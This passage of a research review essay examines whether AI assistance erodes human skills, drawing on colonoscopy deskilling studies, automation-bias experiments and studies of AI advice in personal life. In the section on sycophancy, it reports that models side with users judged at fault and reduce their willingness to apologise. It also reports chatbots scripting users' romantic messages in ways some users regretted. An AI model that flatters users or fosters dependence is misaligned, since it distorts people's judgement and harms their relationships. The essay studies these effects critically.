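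If the AI was responsible, the doctors had probably started searching less actively. They are less likely to have forgotten how to recognise an adenoma, because they had 28 years of experience on average and had used the software for about three months. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when they had AI, which may mean that they were waiting for boxes to appear. Doctors who got into this habit could easily carry it over to days when they worked without AI.

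Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter to the journal that published the study, interpreted the decline as "skill reallocation". They argued that if software reliably spots polyps, doctors can put more effort into exposing the whole lining and deciding what to do about each growth. They considered this shift unsafe only if hospitals don't preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is off or wrong. The Polish study slightly supports their interpretation, since doctors found as many advanced adenomas per patient as before, although these were rare. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori called their study hypothesis-generating and asked for better trials.

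### How much the reassuring studies rule out

Doctors may improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI, which could hide a small loss of skill in the Japanese study. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* welcomed the study's results but noted that the study covered only one centre and that its team included developers of the software.

Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noted that in the same data doctors without AI had found 31 invasive cancers and doctors with it 16, in groups of equal size. They suggested the software might draw attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. In the *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team answered that the cancers averaged about two centimetres across, too large for AI to make much difference, and that the patients had probably differed in ways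 nobody measured. This seems plausible, but it makes the main result less reassuring. If careful matching could leave one group with nearly twice as many cancers, the patients may also have changed over the three years in ways that hid a modest decline.

The Norwegian and Polish results are easier to compare because both teams reported odds ratios. If doctors find something in a share p of their patients, the odds are p/(1 − p). The odds ratio is the later odds divided by the earlier odds, so a ratio below 1 means a decline. The Polish ratio was 0.69 (95 per cent interval 0.53 to 0.89). The ratio for the experienced Norwegian doctors, who are the closest match to the Polish doctors, was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12).

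For a doctor who starts with a rate of 28 per cent, the Polish interval implies a later rate of 17 to 26 per cent, and the Norwegian interval implies 23 to 30 per cent. If the Polish study's two groups of patients were alike, its result rules out the possibility that the rate stayed the same. The Norwegian study rules out a fall of more than about five points, but not a smaller one. A fall of two to five points would fit both studies. If AI had the same true effect in both countries, chance would still produce a gap this large between the two ratios about 7 per cent of the time.

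Much larger studies could narrow this down. Researchers would need about 3,400 procedures in each period to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 28 to 25 per cent. The experienced Norwegian doctors did fewer than 1,100.

The two studies also tested somewhat different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. On average, the experienced Norwegians did their final procedures about four months after their AI-assisted ones. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may fade once doctors stop using the software, in which case both studies could be right. The Norwegian measure also leaves out polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, which doctors would probably be the first to miss if their attention slipped.

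These findings provide little evidence about never-skilling, since even the less experienced Norwegians had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better in independent work than those who had trained without it, but they studied only six doctors. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pooled randomised trials and found that none had later tested trainees without the software.

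### Automation bias

AI can also worsen doctors' decisions while they are using it. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output despite having evidence that should lead one to reject it. A radiologist who is able to read a scan correctly can still accept a wrong suggestion.

The best-known medical experiment on this is by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes how 27 radiologists used a standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

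| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The figures overstate the harm, because part of each gap in accuracy between right and wrong suggestions comes from the benefit of good advice. The researchers also used wrong suggestions far more often than systems in clinical use produce them, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. The experiment shows that wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists, but not how often this happens in a hospital.

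People can also take an AI's silence as advice. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. When the AI failed to mark a cancer, their median detection rate was 39 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for the same cases without AI. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors. But if the effect is real, a missing prompt can mislead people as much as a bad one. The woman with the earpiece might assume her sister is fine because the coach has said nothing.

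Knowing about AI's weaknesses does not reliably protect people. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial in which 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted serious errors in ChatGPT's advice on three cases. About 70 per cent of each group consulted it, and the doctors who got the flawed advice reasoned significantly less well. Because every doctor had taken the course, the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done even worse.

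Doctors also follow bad advice from people. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. Doctors sometimes fail to benefit from good advice, too. Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for those who could not, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The trial did not establish why the doctors gained so little from a system that outscored them.

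### Prompts during a conversation

The medical study with the tool most like the earpiece is Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro's (2026) *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some, an AI assistant listened and suggested diagnoses, questions and examinations on screen. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. After adjustment, these included the right one in 74.6 per cent of consultations with the assistant and 62.3 per cent without it.

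When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong answer as their first choice 55.8 per cent of the time, compared with 38.8 per cent for doctors who couldn't see it. Much of the agreement therefore came from cases that misled both people and software. The study was too small to establish whether the 17-point gap reflects automation bias or chance. The assistant's benefit is also uncertain, because one of the researchers works for the company that makes it, and the doctors without it were not allowed to look anything up, as they could in practice.

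### What carries over to everyday coaching

An all-day coach could easily produce the same habits of waiting for a prompt and assuming that silence means all is well. But the reassuring results from colonoscopy may not apply to it. The detection software leaves most of the work to the doctor, who steers the camera, inspects the lining and judges every box the software draws, whereas an earpiece that supplies whole sentences takes over much more of the conversation.

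Its advice is also harder to check. A doctor can verify a detection box by looking at one spot on the screen, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Sánchez suggests this may be why AI has helped more with detection than with open-ended diagnosis. A line such as "Ask what she's afraid will happen if you wait" is more like a diagnosis. To judge it, the woman has to work out what her sister is feeling, and by then she could probably have thought of something to say herself.

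Medicine also has ways to catch a decline. Doctors usually learn to do colonoscopies without AI first, laboratories tell them whether a growth was an adenoma, and clinics tally the results. The European endoscopy society's *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* sets out what doctors should learn before they adopt AI and how to stay competent. People can start using Muse or Pulse without any such training or checks.

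The counting matters most because the people affected are unlikely to notice a decline. In the three months after the AI arrived, the 19 Polish doctors did an average of 34 unaided colonoscopies each. Their detection rate fell by six percentage points, so each doctor found adenomas in about two fewer patients, a difference they could easily put down to luck. The decline became visible only when researchers pooled 1,443 procedures. The woman may have one difficult conversation with her sister a month, so she has far fewer results to go on.

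The Polish doctors also had days without AI and the Japanese centre had rooms without it, so both groups of doctors kept practising their skills unaided without having to plan it. The user of an all-day coach would have to arrange such breaks herself.

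## What AI advice does in personal and social life

The evidence on AI advice in private life is thinner than the evidence from colonoscopy, because there are no clinical records of how well people handle their marriages. Researchers have read people's chats with AI systems, asked people weeks later what they did, and run short experiments. Nearly all of this work concerns chatbots that people open when they want help. The exceptions are a study of call-centre workers and some trials of health coaching, in which software offered suggestions unprompted.

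### Letting an AI write the message

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. The paper defines a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are false, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions go against her values. The last two criteria are close to the authenticity condition for autonomy. Losing a skill does not by itself count as disempowerment. Someone who has GPS but can no longer navigate by the stars is not disempowered by that loss, but someone who can no longer work out what she wants from her sister may be.

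A transcript seldom shows what a person values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. A conversation had this potential if the AI might have distorted the user's beliefs, or if the user handed over moral judgements or personal decisions. One version of Claude filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another graded the rest from "none" to "severe". For handing over actions, it graded a conversation as mild if the user asked "should I send this now?" but kept the final say, and as severe if the user handed over many decisions in different parts of life.

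Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the AI might have badly distorted someone's beliefs, made up 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development. Almost all of an AI family coach's conversations would be of the riskier type.

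In one group of conversations, Claude wrote people's romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, chose the emojis, and told them how many hours to wait before replying. They apparently sent its messages with few or no changes, then came back for the next one. Although these people asked for each message, this is the closest thing in ordinary use to the whispering earpiece.

In around 50 conversations, people said they regretted sending AI-drafted or AI-coached messages to partners, former partners or relatives. "It wasn't me" was a typical comment. Overall, Sharma and colleagues found signs that someone had acted against their own values in about 270 of the 1.5 million conversations, or 0.018 per cent.

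The researchers also looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was well below average when people showed regret about what they had done, but above average when they had come to believe something false and acted on it. Users therefore seem to give low ratings only for harm they notice.

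These figures could be too high or too low. A woman might ask Claude for a message to her sister and send it unchanged because it says exactly what she means. The study would count that as handing over an action, though she has lost little or nothing. People who regret a message may never tell the chatbot, so the study would miss their regret. Because the researchers looked at each conversation separately, they also couldn't see whether someone had asked for a script once or every day for months.

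Classification errors matter a lot when cases are this rare. Claude's grades were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but an error of one level can still confuse moderate with severe. If Claude wrongly graded one conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would make up about two thirds of the 0.076 per cent. The study also has no comparison group. Someone who tells Claude that they can't make a decision without it may have been just as indecisive before, and may have relied on another person instead.

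### Acting on the advice

Chat transcripts don't show what users do afterwards. For *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, recruited 2,302 people in Britain. Most of them spent 20 minutes discussing a health, career or relationship problem with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. A control group chatted with it about their hobbies. The team contacted people again two to three weeks later.

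About 76 per cent of the people who discussed a problem later said they had followed the AI's advice. That figure is less striking given that 60 per cent of those who talked about hobbies said the same. People were not much more careful when more was at stake, and 62 per cent of those who rated their problem as very serious still said they had followed the advice. Giving the AI details about the person in advance raised the figure only from 74 to 78 per cent, although an assistant like Muse may know far more about its user than this AI was told.

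People who received the advice felt slightly worse straight afterwards than people who had chatted about hobbies, and by the follow-up the two groups felt about the same. Those who followed the advice reported better well-being than those who didn't, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. People whose lives are already improving may simply be more likely to act on suggestions.

It is hard to tell from this trial whether the advice helped or harmed anyone's agency. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot or with a human adviser, and friends might have been just as persuasive. Participants reported their own behaviour, and some may have wanted to please the researchers. The results also don't distinguish between someone who follows advice to book a medical appointment she already meant to make and someone who ends a relationship because a chatbot made it sound hopeless.

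Luettgau and colleagues used a separate AI model to check each reply, and it flagged 0.09 per cent as potentially harmful. The system replaced these before anyone saw them, which an ordinary chatbot might not do.

### An adviser who takes the user's side

AI models can also give bad advice by agreeing too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 leading models on several kinds of personal question. On average, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 49 per cent more often than people did. One set of questions consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these writers to be at fault, but the models sided with them in 51 per cent of cases. These models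 were current in 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

In one of the team's experiments, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an AI model. Half got a model that endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do, and half got one that did not. On seven-point scales, people with the flattering model were about one point more convinced that they had been right, and half a point less willing to apologise, try to improve the situation or change their own behaviour.

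A flattering earpiece could therefore make the woman less likely to ring her sister after a quarrel, even if it never suggested that she stay away. In a 2025 version of the paper, Cheng and colleagues reported that the flattering model was less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. A chatbot also gets only one person's account of a quarrel. An earpiece would pick up what the sister said as well, so it could in principle give fairer advice.

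People rated the flattering model's replies as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. The paper's title calls this willingness "dependence", though it is much weaker than being unable to cope without the AI. In a related experiment with imaginary quarrels, whether people thought the reply came from an AI model or a human made no difference to their judgements.

The experiment measured what people intended to do, not whether they apologised. It also compared a model that took the user's side with one that did not, so part of the gap may come from the second model making people reconsider. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a flattering model with a neutral one that presented several perspectives. In one experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the flattering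 model did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The two studies measured different outcomes, so their results do not contradict each other, but they raise the possibility that being questioned helps people make peace at least as much as flattery hinders it.

### Whether other people start to seem like hard work

Ibrahim and colleagues studied how repeated use of an AI adviser affects people, which a single conversation cannot show. They assigned 1,364 Americans to four groups. Three groups discussed personal matters with a flattering, neutral or challenging model every other day for three weeks, and the fourth had no model.

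At the end of the study, people with the flattering model were less satisfied with their real social lives than people with the neutral one, scoring 5.51 out of 7 against 5.70. The difference is small, with the average person in the flattering group less satisfied than about 58 per cent of the neutral group. The flattering group did not reduce their time with other people relative to the neutral group, but they got less out of it. They also felt almost as well understood by the AI model as by the people in their lives.

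Another of the team's experiments suggests why. After one conversation with a flattering model, people expected that making a friend, partner or relative understand the same problem would take more effort. They were also more likely to feel that they had talked about it enough. After a session with her AI coach, the woman might feel no need to discuss the house with her sister. If so, she would lose practice at such conversations without having decided to avoid them.

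People may choose a flattering coach if they can. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three models without labels, 55 per cent wanted to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to.

All-day assistants also remember their users. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested whether this draws people in faster. Its 992 participants had a relationship-advice session with a chatbot on each of five days. The chatbot remembered earlier sessions for one group, had a profile based on a long questionnaire for another, and started afresh each day for a third. People felt closer to the chatbot and found it more useful as the week went on, but by about the same amount in all three groups, so repetition seemed to matter more than memory.

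By the end of the study, people were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking a friend or an expert. Two of the groups had also become less comfortable asking other people than before, but the group whose chatbot had the questionnaire profile had not. Akbulut and colleagues speculate that a chatbot which draws on a file of facts feels more like a machine, so people are less inclined to treat it as a substitute for a friend. Every group used AI, so the decline might also have come from participants spending a week answering questions about their relationships.

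In both studies, people talked to the AI model because the researchers had scheduled a session. An AI coach that speaks up during family meals would expose people to far more advice, but it might also irritate them sooner.

### Giving up sooner

These studies measured people's attitudes rather than what they could do alone. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) measured unaided performance, though on school exercises. In three experiments, they gave some people a chatbot for a series of problems, then removed it without warning for the last three problems. Others worked alone throughout. Anyone could skip a problem, and wrong answers carried no penalty.

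| Task | Solved without AI, after having it | Solved without AI, never had it | Skipped, after having AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment (305 people) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment (585 people) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension (168 people) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but someone who was bad at fractions could pass that test by copying the chatbot's answers. The second experiment tested people before they had the chatbot, and the gap in correct answers shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

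How people used the chatbot seemed to affect how well they later did without it. In the second experiment, the 61 per cent who said they had mainly asked it for answers later solved 65 per cent of the problems alone. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76 per cent, almost the same as people who had never had AI. But people chose how to use the chatbot, and those who asked for hints may already have been keener to learn.

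Liu and colleagues suggest that people who get answers in seconds start to find ordinary effort unreasonably slow, and may never find out what they could have managed alone. Both ideas apply to personal life, where a good apology can take an evening to write. Part of the gap between the groups may have a simpler explanation: the people without AI had just done about a dozen fraction problems, while the others had mostly watched AI solve them. If so, the effect is closer to failing to gain a skill (never-skilling) than to losing one (deskilling).

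The whole experience lasted about 15 minutes and the test came straight afterwards, so nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted until the next day. The participants also had little reason to try hard, since their pay didn't depend on their answers, and they cared much less about the fraction problems than the woman does about her sister.

### Help that people can learn from

Call-centre workers kept some of their gains from AI help. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents who answered questions by text chat. An AI system followed each chat and suggested replies, which the agent could use, edit or ignore. The system raised the number of problems agents solved per hour by about 15 per cent on average, and by much more among new and less skilled workers.

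The system sometimes broke down, which let the researchers see how agents worked without it. During these outages, agents still worked faster than they had before they started using the system. The gain was larger for agents who had used it longer and who had followed its suggestions more closely. If the argument from deference were correct, the agents who followed the suggestions most closely should have done worst.

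This study comes closer than any of the chatbot experiments to the whispering earpiece, because the suggestions arrived unasked during a conversation with another person. But customers' problems recur, and the agents soon learned whether an answer had worked. A good explanation of how to reset an account is worth remembering because another customer will need it, whereas the answer to one fraction problem doesn't help with the next. Some of the earpiece's lines might also be worth learning, such as "Ask what she's afraid will happen if you wait", which would work in many arguments, but the woman would learn much less from "Ask about the roof".

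The outage results are also mainly about speed. They do not show that agents became better at calming people down, and the most experienced agents' quality of work fell slightly while using the system. Agents who followed suggestions closely may already have been the most eager to improve.

AI practice can teach social skills more directly. In Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues' (2026) *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, 968 Americans each had three short text conversations with AI characters facing troubles such as a lost job or a relative's cancer. Between conversations, participants got personal feedback from an AI coach, watched two short videos, did both, or got no help.

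About 22 per cent of people with the AI coach improved by more than chance variation would explain, compared with 9 per cent of those who watched the videos and 3 per cent of those with no help. People with the coach asked more questions, acknowledged feelings more often and gave less unwanted advice. The coach gave no advice while they talked, so these gains reflect what they could do without help. The results also suggest that the woman might learn more from her earpiece if it gave its advice only after her sister had gone home.

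All three conversations took place in one sitting, though, and an AI always played the person in trouble. An AI model scored the replies on the same qualities that the coach had taught, although independent human raters also tended to prefer the higher-scoring conversations. People's general view of their own empathy did not reliably predict how well they expressed it. Their impression that a coach has improved their conversations may be equally unreliable.

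Feedback seems to be essential to learning from practice. In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2025), 94 novice counsellors practised with AI patients. Those who also received AI feedback became better at showing empathy, reflecting back what a patient had said and asking useful questions. Those who practised without feedback did not improve, and their empathy may have declined. This complicates the idea that practice alone preserves judgement.

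Researchers at Stanford have built a similar coach, Noora, for autistic people. It makes a statement that calls for a sympathetic reply, then gives feedback on the user's reply. According to Stanford HAI's *An AI Social Coach Is Teaching Empathy to People with Autism*, 15 of the 30 people in a randomised trial used Noora for four weeks, doing ten exercises a day, five days a week. The other 15 got no help during that time. Participants were aged 11 to 35. *AI-Driven Interventions for Neurocognitive, Self-Regulation, and Adaptive Skill Development*, a review of randomised trials, reports that Noora significantly improved users' empathetic responses, and PsyPost also reported better face-to-face communication.

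Gains that carry over to conversations with people would be better evidence of lasting skill than gains in chats with AI characters. But the trial was small, and because the comparison group did nothing, it can't show whether an AI coach works better than a patient relative with a list of exercises. Sounding empathetic could also make friendships easier for some users, while for others it could be one more way of masking.

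Noora is almost the opposite of an all-day coach. Its makers wrote the scenarios in advance, limited it to a narrow set of skills and chose not to design it as a substitute for friends. A user finishes ten exercises and then talks to people without it.

### Prompts for healthier habits

Health researchers have tested unrequested prompts for longer than anyone else. HeartSteps, a phone app that suggested short walks and breaks from sitting, is an early example of the just-in-time interventions that the coaching loop is based on. In a trial published by Klasnja and colleagues in 2019, 44 adults used the app for six weeks. Up to five times a day, it was randomized to send a suggestion or not, so the researchers could compare what users did in the next half hour with and without one.

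A suggestion increased people's steps in the half hour after it by about 14 per cent on average over the six weeks. That is 35 steps, or around 20 seconds of walking for most people, and this average increase could have been due to chance. The increase was about 66 per cent at the start but had disappeared by roughly the fourth week, probably because people had got used to the messages or tired of them.

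This fading is discouraging for anyone who hopes that reminders alone will change people's habits. It also offers some reassurance about the power of an all-day coach, because prompts that people ignore are unlikely to take over their decisions. But HeartSteps chose from a stock of messages, whereas a language model can keep generating new messages and new reasons for sending them. The effect also faded while the prompts continued, so the fading does not show whether people walked more or less once the app was gone.

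Newer AI health coaches can help people keep up healthy habits for longer. In *An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program*, Mathioudakis and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 368 American adults at risk of diabetes to a programme led by human coaches or to an app that sent AI-tailored prompts about diet and exercise. After a year, about 32 per cent of each group had met the programme's targets for weight, activity or blood sugar, so the app did about as well as the human coaches. But the trial had no group without a coach, and because it measured results at the end of the year-long programme, it doesn't show what happens when the prompts stop.

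In the older pager trial, most people kept their gains after giving the pager back, but it had reminded them at set times of things they had already decided to do. A walk that an app suggests at a different time each afternoon is probably much harder to turn into a habit.

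## Whether losing a skill matters when the assistant is always there

Even if constant coaching weakens some everyday skills, its defenders can reply that people have given up skills before and are mostly glad they did. Shopkeepers once added up long bills in their heads, and few people who grew up with calculators mind lacking that skill.

### The comparison with mental arithmetic

One argument is that losing a skill matters little when the assistant is always there, because most skills matter for what they get done. If a cheap tool does the job more reliably, people can spend their practice time on something better, and testing them without the tool measures how they perform in a situation they will rarely face. Margondai and colleagues concede that people working with AI are often more capable. They add that the field evidence that people become less capable on their own is thin, and that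 research on earlier technologies mostly points the other way.

Some people who know the technology well expect a similar change. In *Cognitive Skills in the Age of AI* (2026), 8 of 14 participants thought skills such as working memory and problem-solving would become less important as AI outperformed humans. Others expected a smaller decline, because people would still have to evaluate what AI produced.

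However, arithmetic is unusually easy to give up. A calculator costs a few pounds, lasts for years, and no company can change how it multiplies. Its user can catch most mistakes with a rough estimate. For example, 48 times 52 is about 2,500, so an answer of 24,960 must be wrong. Nobody minds who did the sum, either. The comparison is weaker for skills that differ from arithmetic in any of these respects.

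*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) expresses the hope that people who hand over technical tasks will put more effort into judgement and character, but an all-day coach offers help with those too.

### When the assistant goes away

Moxie was a talking robot that coached young children in social skills, such as managing their feelings. Embodied, the American company that made it, sold it for $799. In December 2024, Embodied told customers that a funding round had failed and the company was closing. Moxie needed Embodied's servers to hold a conversation, so parents had to explain to their children that the robot would soon stop talking. Embodied later released software that let owners run Moxie from a home computer, but setting it up took some technical skill.

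A successful company can also take an assistant away. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, until then ChatGPT's default model. Some users relied on GPT-4o for company or advice, and after they protested, OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days. It retired the model from ChatGPT the following February. Users had little say in either case, though neither shows that anyone had lost a skill. In *Responsible Personalisation*, Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026) say designers should plan from the start for the end of a personalised robot's life.

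How much a person should worry about losing a skill depends on how often the assistant is unavailable and what happens when it is. Suppose a person needs the skill n times a year, the assistant is unavailable for a share p of those times, and lacking the skill then causes a loss of L. Keeping the skill is worth n × p × L a year, so it makes sense to keep it if the yearly burden of practising is smaller than that. The figures below are invented to illustrate the formula.

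| | Finding a route | Hard conversations with a relative |
|---|---|---|
| Occasions a year (n) | 400 | 12 |
| Share without the assistant (p) | 1 in 500 | 1 in 50 |
| Extra cost of lacking the skill (L) | 25 minutes' delay | 50 hours of upset |
| Value of keeping the skill, per year | 20 minutes | 12 hours |
| Cost of practising, per year | 2.6 hours | 6 hours |

On these figures, the driver should let her skill fade, but the woman with the earpiece should keep hers, even though the earpiece fails her only about once every four years. If it failed in one conversation in 500, keeping the skill would be worth just over an hour a year, and she could let it fade too.

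The sum probably makes the assistant look safer than it is. It assumes that failures are no more likely in hard conversations than in easy ones, but an earpiece will work worst when two people are shouting over each other. Like Bainbridge's plant operators, the woman would have to take over at the worst moments. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) also summarises research showing that more reliable systems erode people's own abilities, so L may rise as p falls.

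Losing an assistant altogether is different from a brief failure, because the person has no help until they relearn the skill or find a replacement. A driver can install another navigation app in minutes, but the woman would lose her coach's five years of notes on her family unless she could transfer them to a new one.

Losing a skill can leave a user worse off even while the coach keeps working. Suppose a coached conversation is worth £30 to her and one she handles alone is worth £25. The company can charge her at most £5 for its help. If her skill fades until a conversation alone is worth only £5, the company can charge up to £25 for the same help. Competition would keep the price down if she could easily switch to another coach. If she can't, her old skill had been limiting what the company could charge, even when she didn't use it.

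### Judging advice without the skill

A coach that is always available can still give bad advice, and a user who has lost the skill is less able to notice it. Suppose the coach gives forty prompts a day and 2 per cent of them are bad, or 292 a year. A user who spots 60 per cent of the bad prompts will act on about 117 of them. If her skill fades until she spots only 10 per cent, she will act on about 263, more than twice as many, even though the coach has not got any worse.

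Some evidence suggests that people who use AI feel unsure of their ability to check it. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) followed people's problem-solving over three rounds of surveys. In the last round, confidence was about 64 per cent for solving complex problems alone and 59 per cent for checking an AI's solution. The study concludes that people had become worse at checking even straightforward answers. If that conclusion rests on confidence, it goes too far, because people can also lose confidence by learning how often AI makes mistakes.

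Judging a result often takes less skill than producing it. Someone who can't cook can tell that a soup is too salty, and a driver who can't read a map can tell that she has arrived at the wrong place. Other people can also do some of the checking. Most of us rely on others to test our drinking water, and a dietitian could check the meals that an AI coach recommends to thousands of users.

Keeping a skill may make results worse if people use it to overrule an assistant that is better at the task. *Managing the Human Fallback* cites a 2024 meta-analysis which found that people and AI working together often did worse than the better of the two alone, especially when the AI was stronger. For tasks with an agreed right answer, this is a serious objection to keeping a skill in order to oversee the AI.

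It is much less serious for the woman's quarrel with her sister, because no outside inspector knows the family and a good result depends on what she wants. A stronger AI might be better than she is at ending the argument, but she needs to be able to notice if she has lost something she cared about more by ending it.

### Whether a prompted apology is one's own

The value of some acts depends on who performs them. It doesn't matter whether a user or their assistant finds a good plumber, but when a woman tells her sister "I'm sorry I left you to arrange the funeral", her sister cares whether she means it.

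An apology does not have to be in original words. The Bullshit Machines' *Authenticity*, a lesson about language models, says that what matters is whether the words suit the occasion and the speaker is sincere. People often apologise in stock phrases, and couples marry with vows that are centuries old. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz argue in *Bullshit chatbot apologies* that a chatbot's own apologies are empty. An apology expresses remorse, takes responsibility and repairs trust, and Magnus and his colleagues doubt that a chatbot is the kind of agent that can apologise. The woman is that kind of agent, so she can apologise in borrowed words.

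Suppose an AI assistant prompts a woman through an earpiece to tell her sister she's sorry about the funeral. If she has been ashamed for weeks and only needed a push, the apology is hers, just as it would be if a friend had prompted her. It is also hers if she had never thought about the funeral but realises, on hearing the prompt, that she let her sister down. If she repeats the line only because the assistant's suggestions usually calm people, her apology is not sincere.

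People made insincere apologies long before AI, but the earpiece gives the woman so little time to consider the line that even she may not know whether she meant it. Saying it might even make her sorry.

Prompting a declaration of love raises a further problem. If an assistant whispers "Tell him you love him" through a woman's earpiece and she does love him, what she says is true. But her partner will probably assume that she thought of saying it herself, and that may be much of what pleases him. A reminder she set herself is easier to defend, because it carries out a decision she had already made.

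### What an apology proves

*Undermining Mental Proof* (Wojtowicz and DeDeo, 2024) explains why people who receive an apology care about more than the words. The paper calls an action a "mental proof" if it gives others good grounds for believing something about the mind of the person who did it. A detailed apology can show that the speaker understands what she did and how it hurt, because she could hardly describe these things otherwise. The effort she put into it can also show that she values the relationship.

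The second proof works only if apologising is harder for people who don't care. Suppose anyone who has done wrong would spend up to 10 units of effort to be forgiven. Working out a good apology takes 4 units for someone who is sorry, because she has been thinking about it anyway, and 30 for someone who is not. Only the sorry person will bother, so the apology is good evidence that she is sorry. If a tool halves the effort, to 2 and 15, still only the sorry person will apologise. If it cuts both to 1, apologising becomes worthwhile for everyone, and an apology no longer shows who is sorry.

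Wojtowicz and DeDeo describe an experiment by Glikson and Asscher in which people found an apology less sincere, and were less willing to forgive, when the writer had relied heavily on AI. Using AI only to correct spelling or grammar had neither effect.

In person, a sister can test an apology by asking, "Sorry for what, exactly?" Someone who had copied out an AI-written letter would have to answer for herself, but someone coached through an earpiece would be given the answer, so the question would no longer test her apology.

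### How people judge messages written with AI

In 2023, Vanderbilt University sent its students a letter written by ChatGPT about a shooting at another university (Weirich, 2023, *ChatGPT and Emotional Outsourcing*). Experiments suggest that people are particularly likely to object to AI when the message is supposed to express feeling.

Claessens, Veitch and Everett (2025), in *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, ran six studies with 3,935 British participants. People judged AI users most harshly for love letters, apologies and wedding vows, and much less harshly for computer code or schedules. They thought people who used AI for personal messages cared less and were less trustworthy, even when those people were honest about it and gave good reasons. Collins, in *Using AI for love letters can backfire, new study finds*, mentions a newlywed who was deeply hurt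 to learn that ChatGPT had written her partner's vows. Readers in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) also objected to AI in apologies and thank-you letters, and criticised writers for making too little effort.

Using AI does not necessarily make a person seem cold. In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025) asked 280 people to imagine getting a message from a friend called John and to rate his warmth from 1 to 7. Some messages carried a label saying AI had helped write them.

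| Message | Warmth without the label | Warmth with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Boast | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |

The small rises for boasts and blame could be due to chance. If people simply disliked AI users, those ratings should have fallen as well. Khadpe and colleagues conclude that the label makes any message weaker evidence of what the sender is like. When they asked why John had used AI, the most common answer was that he needed help finding the words, and few said he didn't care. Even with the label, John's apology made him seem warmer than blaming his friend did.

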